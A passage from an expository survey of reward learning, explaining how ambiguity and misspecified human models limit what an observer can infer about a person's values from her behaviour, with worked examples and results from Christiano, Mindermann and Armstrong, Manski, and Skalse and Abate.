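Going home at once is worth 0 under both rewards. He should therefore tell her to join and exercise if the original reward is true, and to stay away if the shifted one is. He can't learn which is true by watching her for longer.

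The general reason is that her behaviour shows how rewards at different times trade off under her discounting, while the adviser needs to know how they trade off under his. For her, gaining x now offsets losing x/d(t) after t steps. He values that loss at γᵗx/d(t), which equals x only if γᵗ = d(t). If the two differ, a large enough x of the right sign can change his recommendation.

Skalse and Abate proved that in almost every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, whatever the true reward, some other reward predicts the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The proof covers all three types of person and requires only that d(1), the weight the person gives the next step, differs from γ. Someone with k = 1/9 gives the next step a weight of 0.9, so the theorem does not apply to her if the adviser uses γ = 0.9. A companion theorem still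 guarantees that the problem arises in some environment, because her weights for later steps differ from the adviser's.

This is the strongest case for worrying about ambiguity even with a perfect human model, because the person, the gym and the data all stay the same. The adviser could avoid the conflict by using her discounting from the day she decides whether to buy, and holding her to the resulting plan. Joining and exercising is then worth 1 under both rewards. But he would have to decide that her preferences before buying count for more than her preferences afterwards, and he cannot learn from her behaviour whether they should.

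The theorem shows that a rival reward exists, but that reward may be implausible. In this example, the shifted reward subtracts 24 units for going home if she has bought a membership. An observer who knew that buying a membership did not change how much she valued going home could reject this reward. Skalse and Abate note more generally that restricting the possible rewards can remove the ambiguity. For instance, two different rewards cannot differ by potential shaping if each gives reward on only one kind of step. Such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. The observer cannot check this from the behaviour, because the rewards he has excluded fit it equally well.

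## Why unlimited data does not show which actions are mistakes

Suppose an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation. This would remove much of the ambiguity that comes from watching her in a single environment. But Paul Christiano argues in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that the observer could still fail to find out what she wants.

In what Christiano calls the *easy goal inference problem*, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. We only have to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants, in any reasonable form. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

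For the commuter, the table would have an entry for every timetable, every closed street and every question anyone could ask her. Two rewards that imply different choices when a connection improves could no longer both fit the table, because it lists what she does in that case.

### The argument

Christiano's reasoning has four premises:

1. For many important tasks, we want AI to make better decisions than the best human experts available.
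2. A system that predicts a person perfectly and acts on its predictions does what she would have done, and no better.
3. To do better, the system needs to know which parts of her behaviour serve her aims and which parts are mistakes.
4. Predictive accuracy does not reward the right division between the two, because a prediction concerns only the behaviour they produce together.

The model of mistakes therefore determines everything that the system does differently from the person. In Christiano's words, "it's the main affair".

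The commuter illustrates the first three premises. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, changing trains is slightly better for her, but she still takes the direct train on 47.5% of days, and a perfect imitator does the same. A system that books the change every day has to treat her days on the direct train as mistakes. If she takes the direct train on those days because she likes variety, the system makes her worse off.

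The survey with the order effect illustrates the fourth. The respondent picks A 73.1% of the time when A comes first, and would pick it 11.9% of the time if B came first. An observer with both figures can work out that she prefers B by 0.5 and that first place adds 1.5 to the log-odds, but not that the 1.5 is a mistake caused by a careless habit. She might instead enjoy getting whatever is at the top of a list, so that an option is worth 1.5 more to her there. Both explanations predict the same answers to every such survey. Someone choosing for her from a list with A on top should pick B if she has a careless habit, but A if she enjoys getting the top option.

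Hardly anyone would take the second account seriously, but that is because we already know that people rarely care about the order of a list. Bayes' rule shows why more answers would not help:

P(habit | answers) / P(taste | answers) = [P(habit) / P(taste)] × [P(answers | habit) / P(answers | taste)]

Both accounts give the answers the same probability, so the last factor is 1. An observer who starts out thinking a habit is nine times as likely as a taste will still think so after a million surveys. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) recommends using prior information about a person's values and beliefs to narrow down the values that fit her behaviour. That is sensible, but when two accounts fit equally well, the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. A formal impossibility result extends this point from surveys to all kinds of behaviour.

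The reward remains ambiguous if the observer leaves open whether the 1.5 is a habit or a taste, but if he assumes the wrong one, his model is misspecified.

### Whether imitation is enough

Where human-level decisions are good enough, a system can imitate people, small errors included. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match experts, and he is interested in the problems that remain after that. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a post by Rohin Shah, argues for exceeding human performance because, if safe methods only match it, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe methods that do better. The first premise depends on this forecast about competition wherever imitation would otherwise be good enough.

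A different objection to the second premise is that a system can improve on a person's everyday decisions by predicting what she would decide under better conditions. Steinhardt and Evans describe the view that people's choices are closer to their true values when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. The complete table contains such choices, so a system could look up what the commuter would choose after a year of studying transport with good advisers, and book that ticket today. Christiano himself has written similar proposals.

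Somebody still has to choose the conditions. A year of study might make her wiser, or it might leave her under the influence of a persuasive adviser, and the table has entries for both. Shah observes that schemes like this usually amount to an assumption about mistakes, in this case that people make fewer of them after the right kind of reflection. That assumption may be wrong, but it is far shorter than a list of human biases, so the model of mistakes need not be as complex as Christiano's argument might suggest.

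Imitation also has a limit that reflection may not remove. A comment under *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, another post on the Alignment Forum, points out that mimicking a person works well only if she can understand the world as well as the AI can. If she cannot, she will overlook information the system has, even when she chooses as carefully as she can.

As for the third premise, some tasks require only a small part of the separation. For example, preventing disasters in a city requires knowing that its inhabitants want to stay alive, but not which street plan they would like best.

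### Simple models of mistakes in narrow tasks

Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes can be approximately right in a narrow domain. He thinks the approach can work for driving, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, which have much wider consequences.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tested a program that infers people's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their walks through a small simulated neighbourhood. The program allows for people who discount hyperbolically, people who do not, and people with false beliefs about which restaurants are open. In one test, a person ends up at a donut shop on two walks. On the third, he takes a long route that avoids passing a donut shop and ends up at a vegetarian café.

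A program that allows only for random noise infers that he prefers donuts, because he chose them more often, and treats the detour as noise. The program of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because a person who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to take the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also inferred a preference for the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is not a clear majority.

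In another of their experiments, people saw a single walk in which someone heads towards the café but stops at a donut shop on the way. The viewers knew nothing about his preferences or beliefs. Some wrote that he had given in to temptation, some that he had not known about a closer donut shop, and some that he liked this one better. Temptation was a less common explanation than a false belief or a preference. The program ranked the same explanations highest.

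These results support Christiano's concession about narrow domains, but Evans and colleagues wrote the list of possible errors themselves and judged the program by whether it agreed with human intuition. That test is reasonable for a walk to lunch, where most of us are good judges. It is weaker for decisions in which we want AI to do better than people, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to it.

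Christiano also doubts that a model of human imperfections would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. This is his opinion and does not follow from the four premises.

### Which misreadings a complete table would clear up

Real observers never have the complete table. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a method can predict the available data well and still be wrong about things nobody observes, such as values and beliefs.

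Suppose someone works at a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that models her goal correctly could be right every time, but a small error in its model of her plan could bring it below 99%. Choosing the more accurate program would then mean choosing the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans grant that it is reasonable to expect the details of how she works to reveal her goal, but they point out that language models built on grammatical structure predicted the next word less well than simpler models without it.

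The available records make such errors more likely. Many are brief snapshots of large groups, and few follow one person through a long plan. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between two polls of different voters, 2% may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away from her. Records that follow individuals tend to cover only their online activity. Such records would include a student's evenings on Wikipedia but probably not the exam she was studying for.

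Shah, who introduced the post when the Alignment Forum republished it, notes that the lack of long-term data would not matter to an observer with the complete policy. The same test can be applied to the other examples that Steinhardt and Evans give:

| What happens | Possible misreading | With the complete table |
|---|---|---|
| Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal | She enjoys boring tasks | Goes away: she takes a shortcut if one appears |
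| Someone walks to a café that has already closed | She wanted a walk | Goes away if the human model allows for ignorance: she stays at home if she hears the news |
| Someone takes a drug that does not work | She likes its side effects | Mostly goes away: the table lists what she does after reading the evidence |
| Someone keeps forgetting her passwords | She likes resetting them | Mostly goes away: she accepts an easier way to log in |
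| Alice leaves a tedious task until the last day | She does not care about it | Partly remains: she may ask for an earlier deadline and then resent it |
| A pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex | He wanted to hit someone | Remains: the table lists the blow, whether or not he chose it |
| Bob smokes, and would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed | He values smoking | Remains |

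In the café example, an observer who assumes that people know everything relevant expects a person to behave the same way whether or not she has heard that the café is closed. The complete table shows that her behaviour differs, so he learns that his human model is wrong and that he has to add beliefs to repair it.

### Separating aims from false beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove that an observer can sometimes recover a person's aims without knowing whether her beliefs are true. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two short clips. In clip A, the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge of a grid. In clip B, it takes two steps in a better direction. She picks A because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. An observer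 who assumes that she knows the true layout would infer a large reward at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip a score with two parts:

score = the sum of rewards r(s, a) during the clip + V(final state)

V is the person's own estimate of how well things will go afterwards, and it may be wrong. If two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on r. The observer can then infer V from other comparisons. In the example, the observer finds that V is high at the left edge, although there is no treasure there.

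The theorem has two axioms: a reward function represents the person's preferences between complete futures, and she compares clips by comparing the futures she imagines will follow them. She must also believe that the end of a clip has no permanent effect on how often each state will occur. Under these conditions, if r and some V together fit her choices, r ranks complete futures as she does.

This is an exception to a loose version of Christiano's fourth premise, because here we can distinguish her aims from one kind of mistake using her choices. This works because the axioms rule out the other kinds. If she tends to pick whichever clip comes first, the theorem no longer applies.

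*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites the economists Kőszegi and Rabin for a similar view, that mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them. For instance, a gambler who accepts poor odds on tails after a fair coin has landed heads five times seems to believe, falsely, that tails is now more likely. We can infer this only if we assume that she wants the money and gets no pleasure from betting on tails.

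### Asking people what they want

Bob's case is the hardest in the table because he behaves so consistently. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that he may be in denial about the health effects, or may believe he would relapse whatever he did. We would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. But the theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, so Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not find his true values even with unlimited data from such situations.

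Asking Bob whether he wants to smoke does not settle whether his smoking is a mistake. If he says that he wishes he did not smoke, the complete table already contains that answer, along with the cigarette he lights afterwards, and the observer still has to decide which to believe. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* proposes assuming that inferences from speech and from action should mostly agree, with a rule for the cases where they conflict. Such a rule would itself be a model of mistakes. If the observer always trusted Bob's words, it would go wrong when he was in denial, and if it always trusted his actions, it would help him smoke even when he sincerely wanted to quit.

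*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital programmes for changing health behaviour, asked human raters and language models to predict what people described in short scenarios would do. The models did as well as the raters, but both sets of predictions differed from real behaviour. The study attributes the difference to a gap between imagining an action and carrying it out, and notes that people also tend to be too optimistic about themselves. So what Bob says he will do is poor evidence of what he will do, but it might still be good evidence of what he wants. If he plans to quit and fails, he may have been wrong only about his willpower.

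*New year, new research agenda post* aims to take into account people's preferences about how others should model them. Bob might prefer an assistant to treat his cravings as an affliction, and that preference would supply the missing criterion. The assistant would still have to infer it from something Bob says or does, so it would first need at least a rough model of human behaviour.

### Looking inside the brain

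A table of behaviour omits the process that produces the behaviour. Two people could have identical tables and different thoughts, so brain data might help distinguish between accounts that fit the behaviour equally well. An argument about the table alone does not rule this out. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists using brain data as one of the ways forward. This looks most promising for the pilot, because a reflex and a decision probably involve different processes in the brain.

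We might find that one process produces Bob's craving and another produces his wish to stop. We would still need a reason to call the second his values and the first an obstacle. Christiano accepts that progress in cognitive science might yield an answer, but he thinks it much more likely that we would learn the "question wasn't well defined".

### Whether there is an answer to find

Christiano doubts the foundations of his own "easy goal inference problem". He describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If we asked what the brain as a whole is optimising, he thinks the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values. In a comment under *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, someone who appears to be Christiano calls the problem "probably just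 ill-posed/incoherent" and advises against any approach that depends on solving it.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* assumes the opposite, that values are psychological facts. If so, there are facts for the observer to discover, although behaviour alone may not reveal them. If Christiano is right, no data of any kind could settle some cases, and somebody has to decide them. The adviser in the gym example faced such a case when he had to choose between what the woman wanted before she bought the membership and what she wanted afterwards.

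The doubt is stronger in some cases than in others. Almost everyone would agree that the person outside the closed café made a mistake, and that a survey respondent does not care which option comes first. It is much harder to say what someone really wants when she is tempted or addicted, or changes her mind as a deadline approaches. In those cases, labelling one side of the conflict as error in a human model means taking a position on how she ought to live, and her behaviour cannot show that the position is right.

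## When the human model must itself be learned

An observer who doubts his model of the human can try to learn both the model and the reward from the same behaviour. This still leaves error, though it may be of a different kind.

In the survey with the order effect, write d for the respondent's reward difference between A and B, and b for the amount that first place adds to the log-odds. With β = 1 and A always first, her answers reveal only the sum:

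d + b = 1.0

The true values are d = −0.5 and b = 1.5. An observer who assumes that b = 0 infers d = 1.0, and his error of 1.5 comes entirely from misspecification. If he treats b as unknown instead, his human model is no longer wrong, but the problem becomes ambiguity because he cannot distinguish between d = 1.0 with b = 0, d = −0.5 with b = 1.5, and d = −9 with b = 10.

With the same respondent and the same answers, he can also allow for an order effect of limited size. If he allows for up to 0.5 in either direction, the values of d that fit run from 0.5 to 1.5. The ambiguity is then 1.0, and the nearest of these values is still 1.0 away from the truth. If he allows for up to 1.5, the range widens to −0.5 to 2.5, which removes the misspecification but raises the ambiguity to 3.0.

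His best guess does not improve, because the middle of the range is always 1.0. But once he allows for effects larger than 1, he can see that B might be better.

### Pairs of human model and reward

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program can learn if it assumes nothing about how people turn rewards into behaviour. As in Christiano's thought experiment, the program knows exactly what the person does in every state. It has to find a human model p, which they call a planner, and a reward R that together produce her policy π:

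p(R) = π

A pair that satisfies this equation is *compatible* with her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for every policy and every reward, some human model forms a compatible pair with that reward. To see why, let p be the human model of someone who would follow π whatever she wanted. Then p(R) = π for every R, so her behaviour cannot rule out any reward.

The program also cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the program does, there is a reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose there are two options with rewards between −1 and 1. If one is worth 1 and the other −1, choosing the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the largest possible, and tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1. The program has no grounds for ruling out this case.

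This differs from the ambiguity that arises when an observer watches someone in only one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer can remove that ambiguity by watching an optimal person in enough environments. They consider what remains, such as the scale of the reward, largely superficial. Without the assumption that the person acts optimally, even a complete record of her behaviour in every environment leaves all rewards possible.

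Suppose the commuter takes the direct train every day out of habit, although she wants a short journey and changing trains is a minute quicker. A sensible pair combines a wish for short journeys with a human model that includes the habit. Four other pairs fit her behaviour equally well:

| Human model | Reward | What a program serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| She always does what is best for her | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Book the direct train and leave her life as it is |
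| She would act the same way whatever she wanted | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| She always does what is worst for her | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing everything she now does |
| The sensible human model, reversed | The sensible reward with every sign reversed | Find her the longest journey |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the first three pairs *degenerate*. For the last pair, they define the reversed human model −p, which maps any reward to the policy p would give for its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore reverses the sign twice and gives p(R), her policy.

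### Why simplicity does not single out the sensible pair

Scientists often deal with contrived explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair. One more instruction, to apply the human model to the reward, turns it into a program for the policy.
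2. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For instance, the reward can be "run the policy, and give 1 if the action matches".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. An engineer can write a table of rewards and a rule that maximises them, or a table of penalties and a rule that minimises them. The two programs are equally long and behave identically, so we cannot use simplicity to work out whether the numbers in the table represent what the commuter wants or what she wants to avoid.

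The argument is less conclusive about the degenerate pairs, because the sensible pair might be the simplest of all. If the observer's prior halves with every extra bit of program length, he favours the sensible pair over one 20 bits longer by about a million to one. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest pair, but their arguments for this are informal.

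One argument is that a sensible pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to separate bias from preference in each price. This shows that the pair is complex, but any program that reproduces the behaviour also has to get those prices right, so it will be complex too.

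A better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. If the same behaviour supports several sensible pairs of human model and reward, choosing one takes information that the behaviour does not contain. Mindermann and Armstrong add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. They call this indicative but not a proof.

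Their result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that represents the sensible pair with a single character, but they would have to know the pair already.

Other measures of complexity do not help much. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider a penalty for slow programs, but the degenerate pairs can run almost as fast as the policy. Penalising only a complex reward favours the interpretation that the person wants nothing, and penalising only a complex human model favours the interpretation that the person is always right. A rule that both parts must be about equally complex excludes these extremes but allows mixtures, such as interpreting a commuter as wanting nothing on weekdays and being always right at weekends.

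Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, objects more generally to Occam's razor. He knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he doubts that choosing the simplest one leads to better decisions.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. One example is the belief that a survey respondent does not care which option comes first.

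The theorem therefore leaves open how much a program could learn with a few such assumptions. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a short assumption can single out a very complex reward. Twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to pick one candidate out of a million, however long each candidate's description is. The difficulty is finding the right facts. Excluding the degenerate pairs by name takes very little information, but an explanation that gives the commuter different motives on weekdays and at weekends would still fit.

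We could assume that we know the reward in some situations. If the survey offers two identical items, d is 0 and the log-odds equal b. The observer can then subtract b from the log-odds of the other answers, provided that the order effect is the same there. Alternatively, we could assume that people are close to optimal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests learning methods based on each of these assumptions.

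The theorem also concerns only behaviour, so it does not rule out learning from the process that produces the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of a poker player who can lose only if her opponent holds two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confident betting means he has the tens.

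Her decision procedure could show which it is. She wants the money if the procedure calculates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when that chance is above 50%, but she wants him to win if it calculates her chance from his manner and stays in when that chance is below 50%. To tell these apart, we have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so looking inside her head would require further assumptions about what they mean.

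### Learning the order effect from the survey

Now suppose the survey puts A first in half the questions and B first in the other half, at random. When B comes first, the order effect counts against A, so the log-odds of choosing A are:

A first: d + b = 1.0

B first: d − b = −2.0

Adding the equations gives 2d = −1.0, so d = −0.5. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2b = 3.0, so b = 1.5. The observer has found both the reward difference and the missing part of his human model.

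This does not contradict the theorem, because he assumed almost all of the human model in advance. He assumed that β is 1, that b is a bias he should subtract, and that first place adds the same amount for B as for A. Suppose instead that B has a more striking picture, so that first place adds 2.5 for B and only 0.5 for A. Then d = 0.5 fits both results, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.0. A would then be the better option, and he could not tell from any number of answers to these questions which account is right.

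If the order effect is equal for both options, random order also helps an observer who ignores the effect. He sees her choose A in 42.5% of all questions and infers a difference of −0.30. This difference is too small in size but has the right sign, and his error falls from 1.5 to 0.2.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when an observer can detect a bias in someone who learns from experience. In its model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds or fails, and the observer sees only her picks. Suppose an option succeeds 50% of the time but she mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. She perceives a success rate of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70%. If she misjudges every option in this way, she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed as often as she perceives. The paper proves that no test based on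 her picks can then tell the two users apart better than chance.

Confirmation bias is different because the user dismisses more failures the more she trusts an option. If the observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, while a biased one will probably keep choosing it. If she trusts the option enough at the start, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as he likes with a limited number of forced failures. But he can't use this test to detect a user who overlooks some successes and recognises every failure, since she reacts to forced failures as an unbiased user would. He therefore needs to know roughly what form the bias takes before he can design the right experiment.

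### What weaker assumptions cost

Economists have long worked with data that do not determine a single answer. Manski's basic example is a survey that some people do not answer. Suppose 80% of voters respond, and 60% of those respondents support a proposal. These supporters make up 48% of all voters. The 20% who did not respond could all be against the proposal or all for it, so true support lies between 48% and 68%. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

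A researcher can get a single figure of 60% by assuming that nonrespondents hold the same views as respondents. Manski considers such assumptions rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Conclusions become less credible as a researcher assumes more, a general principle he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

The same trade-off applies to the survey with random order. Write b_A for what first place adds for A, and b_B for what it adds for B. The two results then give d = 1.0 − b_A and d = −2.0 + b_B, and the range of possible answers depends on what the observer assumes about b_A and b_B:

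| Assumption about first place | Values of d that fit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | None |
| It never counts against an option | −2.0 to 1.0 | Either option may be better |
| It also adds similar amounts for A and B, differing by at most 0.6 | −0.8 to −0.2 | B is better |
| It adds the same amount for both | −0.5 | B is better by 0.5 |
| It has no effect | None | The assumption is false |

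Each weaker assumption widens the range of values consistent with the data, so the range is less likely to exclude the true value. If first place adds 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, the true difference of 0.5 lies within the range from −2.0 to 1.0 but outside the narrower ranges.

An observer who only has to choose between A and B for her does not need the strongest assumption. He can choose B if he is confident that the two order effects differ by less than 1, so a bound of 0.6 is enough. He needs a more precise answer only if he has to weigh B's advantage over A against something else, such as a longer wait for B.

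Credible assumptions sometimes give very little information. In 1977, the statistician Cochran rejected ranges like the one for the voters as too wide to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should accept that they cannot always draw conclusions as strong as they would like. He argues that they make assumptions too strong to defend because the scientific community rewards strong new findings and the public wants clear recommendations.

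*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for demonstrations by someone who is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the learner's choices improve until, on average, she loses almost nothing compared with the best policy, he can generally infer only her preferred action in each state. If he assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, he can bound the error in his estimate of the whole reward, depending on how often she visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which is implausible for a learner.

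### Why the two errors are easy to confuse

Ambiguity and misspecification both remain when data are unlimited, and they can produce identical mistakes. Suppose one program assumes b = 0 and another estimates b but starts its search at b = 0. If A always comes first, both can settle on d = 1.0, because with b = 0 that value fits the answers perfectly. Both estimates are wrong by 1.5, and more answers don't improve them. The first program's error is misspecification and the second's is ambiguity, but nobody could tell this from the estimates alone.

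Researchers also classify the same problem in different ways, both reasonable. Mindermann and Armstrong present their theorem as a new kind of unidentifiability, or ambiguity. Skalse and Abate discuss it among attempts to reduce misspecification, because learning the human model is meant to avoid assuming a wrong one.

Studies of either wrong human models or reward ambiguity often assume that the other problem is absent. Amin and Singh study ambiguity by assuming that the person acts optimally, so their human model is correct by definition. Hong and colleagues study wrong human models and call the question of whether the data determine a single reward "orthogonal" to their work. Skalse and Abate object that the data do not determine a single reward in most real cases.

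Their framework covers both errors and treats ambiguity as the special case where the human model is correct. They also prove that a wrong human model cannot make up for ambiguous data. If two rewards call for different decisions but the real process produces the same behaviour for both, the observer sees the same record either way. A wrong human model may lead the observer to a single reward, but it will be the same one whichever of the two is true.

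Whether an error counts as ambiguity or misspecification therefore depends on which human models the observer considered. Anyone who claims that either one is the main obstacle to reward learning must first specify that set of models.

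## Which errors in the human model can be tolerated

Any human model simple enough to use will be wrong about real people in some way. An observer therefore needs to know which errors would spoil the inferred reward and which can be ignored. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this exactly for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data.

### When a human model counts as robust

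The definition starts with a standard of success. A strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while a looser one only requires it to have the same best policies. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they meet the observer's chosen standard.

As before, g is the process that really turns the person's reward into behaviour, and f is the human model that the observer assumes. Skalse and Abate call f *robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

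1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Whatever the person's true reward R₂ is, any reward R₁ that the observer could infer from her behaviour is good enough. This is the core of the definition.
2. f can produce every behaviour that g can produce. Otherwise the observer might see something his model rules out, and what he then inferred would depend on the details of his program.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. The observer would therefore also succeed if his model were right. Without this condition, a model with serious blind spots could pass just because real people never happened to behave in the ways that expose them.
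4. f and g are different. If they are the same, there is no error to tolerate.

Skalse and Abate later added a version that measures the size of the error. It replaces "equivalent" with "at most ε apart", using a distance such as STARC.

The definition leads to a recipe for finding every tolerable error. Suppose f is robust to misspecification with g. Because f can produce everything that g can, each true reward R has a counterpart t(R) for which f predicts the behaviour the person actually shows:

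g(R) = f(t(R))

The observer may infer t(R), so t(R) must be equivalent to R. Every error that f tolerates therefore has the same effect as a harmless change to the reward. We can list these errors by taking all the harmless changes and keeping those that alter the behaviour f predicts.

### What each standard model tolerates

Three kinds of change to the reward preserve the order of policies: potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. The first two do not affect how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves, so they do not correspond to any error in the model of her. Multiplying her reward by c multiplies her Q-values by c, which changes her behaviour in the same way as multiplying β by c. An error in β is therefore the only error a Boltzmann model can contain and still recover the full order of policies.

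The true β may depend on the person's reward in any way. For example, she may choose more reliably when she has more at stake overall. But β must be the same in every state. If the commuter is alert in the morning and careless in the evening, an observer who assumes a single β can rank her policies in the wrong order.

The same argument applies to the maximum causal entropy model, which recovers the full order only if its sole error is in the weight α.

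The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error if the observer only needs the best policies. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer using it will find them if and only if, in every state, the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If several actions tie for best, she must take them equally often. They add that the observer could probably drop the requirement that she takes every action sometimes, because most sensible programs would treat an action she never takes as a very rare one.

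Suppose options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and someone picks them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 correctly infers that A is best, but he also infers that C is better than B by log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4 units, when it is worse by 1. The STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one is 0.66. If the observer chooses on this person's behalf, he will choose correctly when A is available, but he will wrongly pick C over B when it isn't.

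The optimality model tolerates no errors. A tolerable error would have to correspond to a change to the reward that preserves the best policies but alters the predicted behaviour. No such change exists, because optimal behaviour depends only on which actions are best. If the observer needs the full order of policies, the optimality model usually fails even when it is right, because optimal behaviour does not reveal that order.

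| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the full order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and some others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong α |

A human model can tolerate errors only if it responds to details of the reward that do not matter for the observer's purpose. Overall scale is such a detail, and Skalse and Abate expect most new human models to respond to it. They prove that a *continuous* model, in which a small enough change in the reward changes behaviour by as little as we like, must respond to scale unless it predicts the same behaviour for every reward. If such a model ignored scale, we could shrink any reward towards zero without changing the behaviour,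 so every reward would have to produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero.

The Boltzmann model tolerates random slips, which usually leave the best action the most common one. It does not tolerate many of the systematic errors in the earlier examples. The survey respondent picks A 73.1% of the time because it comes first, although she prefers B. Alice puts off her task on eight days out of nine. The commuter who maximises causal entropy takes the direct train on 63% of days, although changing trains is slightly better for her. In each case the most common action is not the best one, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will recommend the wrong action.

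With the STARC distance, there is also an exact condition for keeping the error below a given size. Suppose the observer can accept an error of 0.1. The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models meet this target if the person behaves exactly as they predict for a slightly altered reward. Not counting scaling, shaping and redistribution, the alteration can be up to 19.9% of the length of the standardised true reward, measured before that length is set to 1. It is hard to tell from this condition whether a particular psychological bias is tolerable, and Skalse and Abate call it opaque. They therefore studied some specific errors separately.

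### A slightly wrong discount factor

The human model includes the discount factor and the transition function, because a person's Q-values depend on both. An observer can be wrong about how much the person discounts the future or what she expects her actions to lead to. If the commuter believes that her connection holds 95% of the time when it really holds 80%, she acts on a transition function that differs from the real one.

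In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three standard models can guarantee even the correct best policies if the assumed discount factor or transition dynamics are wrong. They presumed that a small error would still lead to a similar reward, but left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward.

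The theorem shows that any error in the discount factor or the transition function, however small, rules out a guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5. For the discount factor, this requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 very large on a scale that ends at 1. For comparison, if three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, swapping the rewards of the best two gives a distance of exactly 0.5.

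The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a person would behave in the same way with either of two rewards, R₁ and R₂. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so he arrives at the same estimate R̂. Then

distance(R₁, R₂) ≤ distance(R₁, R̂) + distance(R̂, R₂)

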